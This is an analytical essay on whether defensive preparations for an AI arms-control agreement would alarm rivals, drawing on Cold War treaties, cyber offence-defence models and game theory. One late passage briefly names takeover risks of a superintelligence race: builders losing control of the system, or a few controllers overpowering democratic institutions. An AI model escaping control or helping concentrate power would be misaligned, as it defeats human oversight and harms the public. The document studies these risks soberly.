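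The companies had a good defensive reason for the research. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. Finding a weakness early also gives defenders time to replace the system. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

But a foreign government would also notice that American companies had found something valuable to code-breakers and promptly shared it with a government that employs thousands of them. The foreign government would have only American assurances that nobody would use the discovery against its messages. Switching to the new standards immediately would not protect old messages that someone had already recorded.

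The public warning should have reduced the alarm somewhat, because China can adopt the safer standards too. A pause would have helped less, because China could not have verified it and the companies would still have known what they had already learned. It might also have delayed defenders. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

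### Watching from inside a rival's networks

On computer networks, gathering intelligence begins with the same steps as building weapons, though it may seem less threatening. Ben Buchanan explained this in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A state that wants to stop an attack breaks into its rival's networks and stays there to see the rival's tools and targets in advance. A state preparing an attack does the same. The victim who finds the intruder can't tell whether it came to spy or to attack, and an intruder who came to spy could later decide to do damage without breaking in again.

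The US and China have each accused the other of preparing to attack its infrastructure. In August 2026 US authorities announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported the Chinese foreign ministry's response. The ministry said the accusation lacked evidence, and accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing the means for large-scale sabotage.

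An AI agreement could make this worse by giving both sides more to look for. IFP's plan for American intelligence includes spying on the computer systems of Chinese laboratories. An American spy searching those systems for a forbidden training run would have access to the same machines as one sent to steal or sabotage the model. China would have little reason to believe that the intruder was only checking compliance.

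### Secrecy, and defences that make an attack safer

Openness would make many of these activities less alarming, but defenders have good reasons for secrecy. An attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws in a country's power grid to choose targets. The cryptography companies withheld their methods for the same reason. Their secrecy protects everyone from criminals, but it also prevents a rival from checking what the research is for.

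Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret collection of flaws in a rival's software fits that description. To an outsider, a country's secret collection of flaws in its own software looks much the same, especially when both countries use the same products.

The US government adds to the uncertainty by keeping some of its AI oversight secret. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This may well be sensible safety work, but to officials in Beijing it could look like an intelligence agency choosing which models to keep for itself.

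Some defences alarm a rival even though everyone can see that they are defences. In 1936, according to Winston Churchill, Germany's foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid. The forts could not move, but they would leave Germany freer to threaten its other neighbours. Jervis gave a second example from 1973, when Egypt needed air defences covering the battlefield to be able to attack Israel.

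Good cyber defences could alarm a rival because they weaken its threat of retaliation. Suppose a state would gain 70 units from attacking its rival's networks but expects to lose 100 to retaliation, so it has no reason to attack. If its own defences then stop 60% of the retaliation, the expected loss falls to 40 and the attack brings a net gain of 30. The rival may therefore dislike even a programme that only repairs the other side's software.

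This worry is weaker between nuclear powers. Even a perfectly protected power grid would not save the United States or China from the other's missiles, so neither could assume that it could safely launch a large cyberattack. But a smaller attack that seemed unlikely to provoke nuclear retaliation might still become more tempting.

### Whether more investment favours the attacker

Much of this alarm would matter less if AI made defence much easier than attack. In 2019 the AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that whether attack or defence is easier can change as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their finding that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

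As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 |

When both sides are poor at searching, the attacker finds little. Better tools help the attacker at first, because the defender still misses a lot. As the tools improve further, the defender finds nearly everything and the attacker has little left to use.

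The example also suggests why China would worry about a model it can't use. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender finds only 50%, the attacker can use 45 flaws, more than in any row of the table. A stronger model could eventually make both countries safer if both can use it, but if only one can, the other is much less safe.

In practice, the two sides often find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But users install fixes late, programmers keep adding new flaws, and an attacker may need only one good flaw to succeed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses that the argument assumes defenders will invest.

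Garfinkel and Dafoe's results also varied a lot between technologies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that missiles probably favour the attacker, and suggests that some AI capabilities might too. Even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Newer work on AI in cybersecurity is less encouraging for defenders. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the contest with a ratio, R, which is the effect of one more unit of offensive AI divided by the effect of one more unit of defensive AI. If an extra unit of offence raises insecurity by two points and an extra unit of defence lowers it by four, R is 0.5, which favours the defender.

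In the model, offensive AI strengthens attacks directly and also erodes the target's defensive AI. The erosion is zero when the target has no defensive AI and grows as the target adds more. A defender can therefore start with R below 1 and lose some or all of this advantage as it invests in defensive AI. R compares only the next unit of spending on each side, so an R above 1 doesn't mean the attacker will win.

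*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) suggests that moderate defences might provoke the most effort from an attacker. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first works harder to keep up. Beyond a certain point the attack is no longer profitable enough, so the attacker cuts back and eventually gives up. The model describes an attacker who cares about profit, and a government that fears for its survival might keep going long after a criminal would have stopped.

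None of these models measures the current balance between attack and defence in AI. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the overall balance as unclear and often contentious, and the later models don't resolve that uncertainty. A cautious government would probably assume that attack has the advantage for now, and so would its rival.

### What the alarm costs

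In the earlier example, the defences stopped being worthwhile if they nearly doubled the rival's 10% chance of cheating. A violation had a 20% chance of escaping timely detection. Without defences, a violation that escaped would cause 1,000 units of damage, so the expected loss was 20 units. The defences cost 5 units and reduced the damage to 400.

If *p* is the rival's chance of cheating once the defences exist, their total expected cost is *p* × 0.2 × 400 + 5, or 80*p* + 5. This reaches 20 when *p* is 0.1875.

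| Rival's chance of cheating once it sees the defences | Expected cost with defences | Compared with 20 without them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no alarm) | 13 | saves 7 |
| 15% | 17 | saves 3 |
| 18.75% | 20 | breaks even |
| 25% | 25 | costs 5 more |

An alarmed rival may also hide its work better. If the chance that cheating escapes timely detection rises from 20% to 30%, the break-even point falls to 12.5%, so a fairly small increase in cheating would mean the defences were not worth having.

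A weaker defence can be the better choice if it does not alarm the rival. Suppose offline backups and spare parts cost 2 units, prevent only 30% of the damage, and leave the rival's chance of cheating at 10%. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.2 × 700 + 2 = 16. The stronger defences have a lower expected cost only if they keep the chance of cheating below 13.75%.

These calculations depend on how much a particular defence would change a rival's mind, which no government knows. Governments are also likely to guess too low. Jervis noted that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others, so a government that knows its own project is defensive may not consider the rival's reaction at all.

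### Can anyone tell offence from defence?

Jervis's scheme depends on a distinction between offensive and defensive weapons that may not exist. Between the world wars, diplomats at disarmament conferences spent a lot of time trying to draw this distinction, with little success. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

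Jervis accepted that no simple definition separates offensive weapons from defensive ones, but he agreed with the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that some weapons clearly belong in one group or the other. Most of the delegates agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Forts are clearly defensive because they can't occupy another country's territory.

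AI tools may allow some of the same sorting. AsiaOne reported that in October 2026 China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI tools for generating and altering malicious software, but only restrict exports of tools for discovering flaws. The draft treats the first kind of tool as much closer to a weapon. This distinction works for finished tools but helps less with a general model that can do both jobs on request.

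The offence-defence balance is also hard to define. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the phrase for several things, including how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. If attacks became easier and more common but each one did less damage, for example, the balance would favour the attacker by one measure and the defender by another. The paper concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, and that the goal should be to help defence either way.

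The political scientist Charles Glaser has suggested a more practical test, comparing a world where both sides have a technology with one where neither does. By this test, if both countries had a tool for finding software flaws, it could count as defensive if they made repairs quickly and offensive if repairs were slow, so the answer would depend more on maintenance staff than on the AI model.

### Rivals that are not afraid

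The security dilemma explains conflict between states that would rather be left alone, but not all states would. Jervis warned that people who take the dilemma seriously may mistake an aggressor for a frightened state. British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. They chose a policy that would have suited a peaceful Germany, and it helped bring disaster to Europe.

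Dodge and Hochberg, who believe that Beijing intends to cheat, would say that worrying about alarming China repeats this error. The Chinese statements of 2026 can't show whether Beijing is frightened or ambitious, because either kind of government would want its own version of Mythos. Building defences doesn't reveal a government's intentions either, because an aggressor also wants protection against retaliation.

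A government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces can still compare the risks. Suppose the losses are the same as before, and that a frightened rival has a 5% chance of cheating if it sees no defences and a 25% chance if it sees them. For an aggressive rival, seeing defences lowers the chance from 50% to 30%. Preparing defences would then raise the expected loss from 10 to 25 if the rival is frightened, but lower it from 100 to 29 if the rival is aggressive.

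With these numbers, preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is aggressive is more than about 17%. The threshold is low because failing to prepare for an aggressor is much worse than needlessly alarming a frightened rival. It would be higher if doing so could also destroy an agreement that protects both sides from a greater danger than each other, such as an AI that neither could control.

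## What happened when states built defences under earlier treaties

Three Cold War treaties show how rivals have reacted to defensive preparations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets its members prepare defences against germ weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year limited defences against missiles. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not mention defences, but American military leaders supported it only on condition that the United States prepare for Soviet cheating. The record needs careful reading, because a government that wants new weapons can cite a rival's defences as the reason even when they are not.

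### Biological defence without inspectors

The convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect on March 26, 1975, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members may not develop, make or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. A laboratory can therefore grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, but not for use in an attack. The convention sets no numerical limits. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) observed that judging whether defensive work is legal depends largely on judging intent, and that people judge intent partly by whom they regard as an enemy.

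Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and included on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union left both provisions out of the text they negotiated, as Leitenberg (2014) recounted in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The convention still has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union took advantage of this. At the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a large expansion of the Soviet offensive programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) counted 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

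At least seven or eight of the plants were mainly reserve capacity. If the leadership expected a major war with the United States, it could order them to start production, and within a year they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents. An inspector who visited in peacetime might have found no weapons, much as an inspector might find a reserve of AI chips doing ordinary civilian work.

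American intelligence suspected the Soviet Union of cheating but did not know how much. In 1979 an illegal military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax and caused an outbreak in the city. The fuller picture came only from defectors. The first, the director of a major laboratory, reached Britain in late October 1989, nearly 18 years after the Central Committee's decision.

Exposing the programme did not end it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Soviet documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to abolish it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, then stalled the talks on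 access until they collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

This is one of the clearest tests of Iklé's question about what happens after detection. The United States and Britain had a senior insider's account, and from 1992 they were dealing with a Russian government that wanted good relations. They got real access to the civilian sites and helped convert them to legitimate work, but they did not get real access to the military sites.

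### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too. President Richard Nixon unexpectedly announced the end of the American offensive programme in November 1969. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965, and after the announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971. The deception stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet expansion.

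Leitenberg has given different accounts of how much the deception affected the Soviet programme. His 2012 book with Zilinskas suggested that it "may have led to" a huge increase in Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). A summary of the book, Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, makes the weaker claim that the deception may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. In 2014 Leitenberg, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

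These accounts are compatible if the lie enlarged one part of a programme that the leadership would have run anyway. The surviving documents can't show whether it did. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained in 2006 cover only 1986 to 1992 and contain no reference to the American deception.

Ambition and institutional habit explain more of the Soviet programme's history. It began in 1928, when no other country had one, and continued through every later change in the country's enemies. A small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the general staff and officials from the arms industry kept it going after 1972. The military routinely lied to the Politburo about it. Its great expansion came just after the United States had given up its own biological weapons, so it did not follow any real increase in the American biological threat.

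Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 extended work already visible in the old American offensive programme, and the Pentagon had carelessly published some of that programme's technical details. But nothing in Leitenberg's account suggests that Moscow was reacting to American vaccines, detectors or protective equipment. If Moscow acted partly out of fear, it feared an American offensive programme that no longer existed.

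### The American projects of 2001

The United States later tested the convention's limits with defensive work of its own. On September 4, 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three secret projects:

- Clear Vision, in which the CIA built and tested an incomplete model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, because it feared that someone was selling the real thing
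- Bacchus, in which Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see how easily terrorists could do it and whether their purchases would give them away
- part of Project Jefferson, a plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made, to check whether the American military's vaccine worked against it

Clear Vision and Bacchus used only harmless substitutes for germs, and the anthrax work had not begun. The government had first asked Russia for a sample of the strain but never received one. All three projects followed the same reasoning as Zelikow and colleagues' proposal to build hostile AI in order to study it.

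Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that Clear Vision was legal because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official disagreed, arguing that the convention's ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, thought the research was "foolish, but not illegal" and considered the secrecy the real mistake.

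The dispute arose partly because the projects closely resembled an attacker's preparations. Zanders and colleagues listed activities that specialists had come to treat as possible signs of an offensive programme, including making new strains, developing delivery systems and building production plants. The American projects covered all of these. Some American officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* objects to "threat assessment" of this sort, which it considers less credibly defensive than work on filters, detectors or training for emergency crews.

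Secrecy made the problem worse. The United States had a better record than most members of declaring its biological defence work. One analysis of the 1998 declarations, which Zanders and colleagues cited, found 18 American facilities and annual spending of about $88 million. But the government had never declared the Nevada plant or the bomb tests. Project Bacchus, which built the plant, cost only $1.6 million, less than 2% of the declared annual budget, but its omission gave other governments a reason to wonder what else the United States had left out.

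They had good reason to wonder, because nobody in Washington seems to have had a full list of the projects either. The Pentagon did not report the germ factory to the White House, and aides never briefed President Bill Clinton on any of the projects, although he took a strong interest in biological weapons. A government that doesn't know about all its own projects can't credibly assure a rival that they are all defensive.

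### How other countries reacted

*International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) found that European states stayed silent in public, though one European official worried that it would now be "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate defence. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, American allies said privately that they would have complained openly if the attacks of September 11 had not happened a week after the research became public.

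The official's worry came true within weeks. At a conference on the convention that November, the United States accused Iran, Iraq and four other states of having offensive programmes. Iran rejected the charge and pointed to the secret American projects. Zanders and colleagues noted that after the disclosures several suspected countries had denied any interest in biological weapons, and argued that the American position helped such countries explain away suspicious work. The projects mainly made it harder to condemn other states' weapons programmes, and no public evidence shows that they led any state to start or expand one.

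The projects may also have lost the convention its best chance of getting inspectors. By 2001, negotiators had spent six years on a protocol that would have required annual declarations of defensive programmes and allowed up to 120 randomly selected visits a year. The United States rejected it on July 25. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting the secret projects was a significant reason, but Pentagon spokesperson Victoria Clarke answered "Absolutely not" when reporters asked whether the projects and the rejection were connected.

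The official objections are fairly strong even without the secret projects, and most of them would apply to AI. American officials argued that illegal laboratories could be small, temporary and unremarkable, so inspectors would probably miss them. The country had perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Visits could expose companies' trade secrets. Full declarations of defensive work would show enemies where the country was weak, while any exemption for sensitive work could let a cheater hide illegal work. Several other governments shared some of these concerns but wanted to keep negotiating. The conference ended in December without a final declaration, after the United States proposed at the last minute to end the negotiating group's mandate.

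### Why a treaty limited missile defences

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) not to defend their national territories as a whole against nuclear missiles. Each could defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

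The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because, according to its preamble, this would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. Each country relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so if one built a shield, the other would have to build more missiles to get through it. Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) explains that the Johnson and Nixon administrations had also concluded that a shield against a large Soviet attack would not work. The United States was therefore giving up a defence its leaders did not think they could build. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

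Suppose a state thinks it can deter an attack only if 200 of its warheads would get through. It needs 200 warheads if its rival has no defence, 400 if a defence might stop half of them, and 2,000 if it might stop 90%. The state has to order its weapons years in advance, so it may well plan for the 90% that its rival hopes to achieve. If the finished defence stops only 10%, about 222 warheads would have been enough, but the state may already have built 2,000.

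This race is usually cheaper for the attacker. Facini and Stewart (2025) pointed out in *We Might Regret Golden Dome’s Greatest Ambition* that extra missiles and decoys cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

Compliance was fairly easy to check because interceptors need launchers and large radars, which stay where they are. Each country used its own satellites to check, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were looking for. A standing commission discussed ambiguous cases, and a country that wanted to leave the treaty had to give six months' notice and explain why.

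### The American withdrawal and the new Russian weapons

President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he said that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue states", and that leaving it would not undermine Russian security. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, as the Arms Control Association had reported it would.

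Russia at first seemed to accept the withdrawal. PBS (2001) reported that President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, and that Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. In 2002, Russia and the United States signed a treaty that further reduced their strategic nuclear forces. For a while, the end of limits on defence coincided with cuts in offence, contrary to the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty.

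The American system that followed was small, and Washington stressed that it was aimed at countries like North Korea. Russian officials came to see it as the start of a much larger system. They asked for legally binding guarantees that the United States would never aim its defences at Russia's nuclear forces, but did not get them. The New START treaty of 2010 included only a sentence in its preamble about the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons.

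On March 1, 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, among them a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an undersea drone. He said that Russia had not only protested against American missile defence but had also worked intensively on new weapons ever since the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). In October 2025 he announced successful tests of the cruise missile, called Burevestnik, and the drone, called Poseidon.

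Putin's explanation is open to doubt. Reif (2018) noted in *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* that the speech came shortly before an election, that many of the weapons were at an early stage, and that existing American defences could not have stopped Russia's large arsenal. US Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said the new weapons did not change the strategic balance. Facini and Stewart wrote that Russia had justified the weapons "explicitly — if not legitimately" by American defences.

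But the weapons' designs are stronger evidence than the speeches. A weapon that travels through the sea or flies low for a very long distance avoids the part of space where American interceptors work. A government that wanted only prestige, or only more destructive power, could have bought ordinary missiles instead. American defences therefore probably influenced the kinds of weapons Russia chose. It is much less clear that they made Russia spend more or build a larger arsenal than it otherwise would have.

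Putin's two statements may be consistent, since Russia could overcome the defences that existed in 2001, but by 2018 had spent years preparing for what they might become. Reif also reported a broader Russian fear that advanced conventional weapons could destroy much of Russia's arsenal in a first strike, leaving only a few missiles for the defences to stop.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the kind of national missile defence that Russia had said it feared. The system, now called Golden Dome, is meant to defend against attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. It would include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty had banned.

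In May 2026 China and Russia jointly called the US Golden Dome missile shield an "obvious threat to strategic stability", according to the Miami Herald's *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. A year earlier they had accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike first. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reported that they also called the shield an obstacle to nuclear arms control. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and no treaty now limits how they respond.

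China had distrusted much smaller defences. The United States said its anti-missile battery in South Korea was aimed only at North Korea, but China still punished South Korea with a long campaign of economic pressure. Air University's *PRC Response to Golden Dome* (2025) describes Chinese experts as especially worried that Golden Dome shifts American defences from "rogue states" to large nuclear powers, which the executive order names explicitly.

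Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argued that the missile defence project could make the United States less safe even if it never works. They saw no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future. But rivals also react to what a defence might one day do, and the project's huge budget and ambitious goal give them reason to expect a capable one. Rivals could respond by adding warheads or building weapons that destroy satellites.

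Supporters reply that Russia and China began developing their new weapons long before Golden Dome, when American defences were still limited. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* similarly points out that both countries had been expanding their nuclear and missile forces for years. This is true, so Golden Dome can't have started the build-up, though it could still add to it. The earlier weapons also came after the 2002 withdrawal, so American defences in general could still be a cause.

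Golden Dome's initial aims have become more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, said in September 2026 that its priorities were defending against a surprise attack on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue nations. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he expects to finish a first stage in 2028, mostly with existing equipment, and a more advanced stage by 2035. He put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that a system that did everything in the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has refused to brief the office on what it is building, so Moscow and Beijing probably can't tell which of the two systems to expect.

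Funding may decide the future of Golden Dome, the US missile defence project, before anything else does. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators cut the president's $17 billion request for the project in a draft bill in November. The White House was meanwhile asking Congress for permission to spend $5 billion more under a stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026). The project's deputy director said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that work was continuing on money already committed. Russian and Chinese planners have little reason to be reassured by one budget vote, because contractors will start flight tests of the space interceptors in 2027 and a later Congress could restore the money faster than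 Russia or China could design and build a new missile.

### The safeguards behind the test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty restricted its members less than the other two treaties did. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on August 5, 1963, and 125 countries now belong to it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The negotiators had wanted to ban every test but could not agree on how to monitor underground ones.

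The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, worried that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to relax its guard. They made their support conditional on four "safeguards", which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* traces through later decades.

| What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963 | What became of it |
|---|---|
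| Aggressive underground testing | Continued until the United States stopped testing in 1992 |
| Modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists | Kept, with a 1993 programme to preserve weapons skills without testing |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Reduced to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred all spending on it in 1993 |
| Better detection of violations and better intelligence on Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | Kept, and split into two separate safeguards in 1990 |

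The safeguards were almost purely a hedge. President John F. Kennedy promised Senate leaders in writing that he would carry them out. This won over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Without the safeguards, the agreement might not have existed.

The Soviet Union could have read American readiness to resume atmospheric testing as a sign that the United States planned to leave the treaty. The Joint Chiefs wanted to be able to test in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, but also if American security required it for any other reason. The Soviet Union stayed in the treaty anyway. The safeguards were public and neither state could have hidden an atmospheric test, so both had little reason to fear a secret head start.

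Both sides also overlooked small breaches. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and dust across borders. American officials privately described some of the Soviet leaks as "technical violations", but a "gentlemen's agreement" kept the two governments from criticising each other in public (National Security Archive, *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2013). The State Department also worried that secret Pentagon programmes to monitor French atmospheric tests might themselves breach the treaty.

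The safeguards deserve only part of the credit for this calm. Public fear of radioactive fallout also supported the treaty, and because the treaty let both countries continue developing weapons, leaving would have gained them little. A treaty that demanded more might have put the same safeguards under much greater strain.

Underground tests, the safeguard that had helped win support for a treaty on testing, also advanced both sides of the race between missiles and missile defences, which the ABM Treaty then tried to slow. In 1971 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, credited the tests with greatly improving two American missiles and making an effective missile defence possible.

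The readiness to resume atmospheric testing faded without an enemy having to object. Maintaining it was expensive, the tests would have been unpopular, and underground testing had made them less useful. A government that plans to restart its AI development after a violation should expect similar pressure to cut the budget for something it hopes never to use.

Safeguards also don't always win a treaty enough political support. In 1999 the Joint Chiefs supported a ban on all nuclear tests, again with a list of conditions, and the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Opponents thought the government had neglected the old safeguards and doubted it would carry out the new ones. Some supporters of a total ban disliked the safeguards for keeping the nuclear weapons industry strong.

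### Declared defences against chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also lets its members work on protection, but it adds a quantity limit and inspections. A member may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. It must declare the sites that make them, open those sites to inspection, and report each year on its protective programme.

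International inspectors prioritised these sites even when money was short. In 2001, they completed only 197 of 293 planned inspections because of a budget crisis. According to Zanders and colleagues, they still made every planned visit to facilities handling the most dangerous chemicals, but only 29% of those planned for plants handling the lowest-risk listed chemicals.

A defensive laboratory is less alarming when a rival knows where it is and roughly how much it holds. This limits how much damage the declared laboratory could do, though it does not reveal the owner's intentions or rule out a second, undeclared laboratory. Inspectors can check a one-tonne limit with records and scales. AI has no equally convenient unit, because the harm one copy of a model can do depends on how many chips are running it.

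### Where AI differs

AI resembles biology more than missiles or nuclear tests, because both are thoroughly dual use. But several differences make the older cases unreliable guides.

Private companies do much of the work on AI. A contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, ran the bomb tests in the American biological projects, but the government had ordered them and could at least have kept a complete list. An AI company may discover a dangerous ability that no official asked it to look for. Like the Clinton White House, its government could then have to answer for work it did not know about, even if it had neglected nothing. But AI companies have customers and staff in many countries and publish more than weapons laboratories do, so a rival may learn of the discovery sooner.

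AI also changes much faster than missile defences. Russia took almost 16 years after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty to present its new weapons, and the full Golden Dome is due in 2035. Diplomats had time to object, negotiate and sometimes reach a deal. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5, the model that so worried Chinese officials, about five months after releasing it. By the time a treaty commission had studied such a model, it would be obsolete. Mistaken fears might also pass more quickly, since a rival could see within a few months whether a defensive project had led to attacks.

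Wide civilian use of AI makes it harder to separate defences from everything else. The ABM Treaty could limit interceptors and launchers because they had no civilian use. Even in biology, the American government thought that tens of thousands of sites were too many to list, and AI is spreading through far more of the economy than biology. A country could more easily hide a Soviet-style programme among so many legitimate users, and a country without one would find it harder to prove that.

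The other difference is that software is easy to copy. The United States could destroy its germ stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and convert the buildings where it had made them, but a government that deletes an AI model can't prove that it kept no copy. But copying also lets one country's defences protect another country. Unlike an interceptor that guards only Washington, repaired software protects anyone who installs it.

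## When defences steady an agreement and when they start an arms race

American preparations for Soviet cheating helped make a test ban possible in 1963. American missile defences, by contrast, probably influenced the kinds of nuclear weapons Russia later built. Whether a defence steadies an agreement or starts an arms race depends largely on how it changes each side's reasons for cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers a way to work that out.

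Katzke and Futerman used it to argue that states deciding whether to race for superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

People who want the United States to race argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accepted this for the sake of argument and found three risks in racing. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it succeeded. The builder could lose control of a system stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A government that understood these risks would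 not want to race alone.

A government might still race out of fear. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared most about its own survival would therefore build superintelligence.

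### How much trust restraint needs

The numbers below illustrate a trust dilemma. They show how much one state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 2/3.

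Now suppose the state has prepared backups, spare parts and repaired software, so that a rival's cheating does less harm. If holding back while the rival races is worth 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1/3. Holding back can then be the better choice even if the state thinks its rival will probably race.

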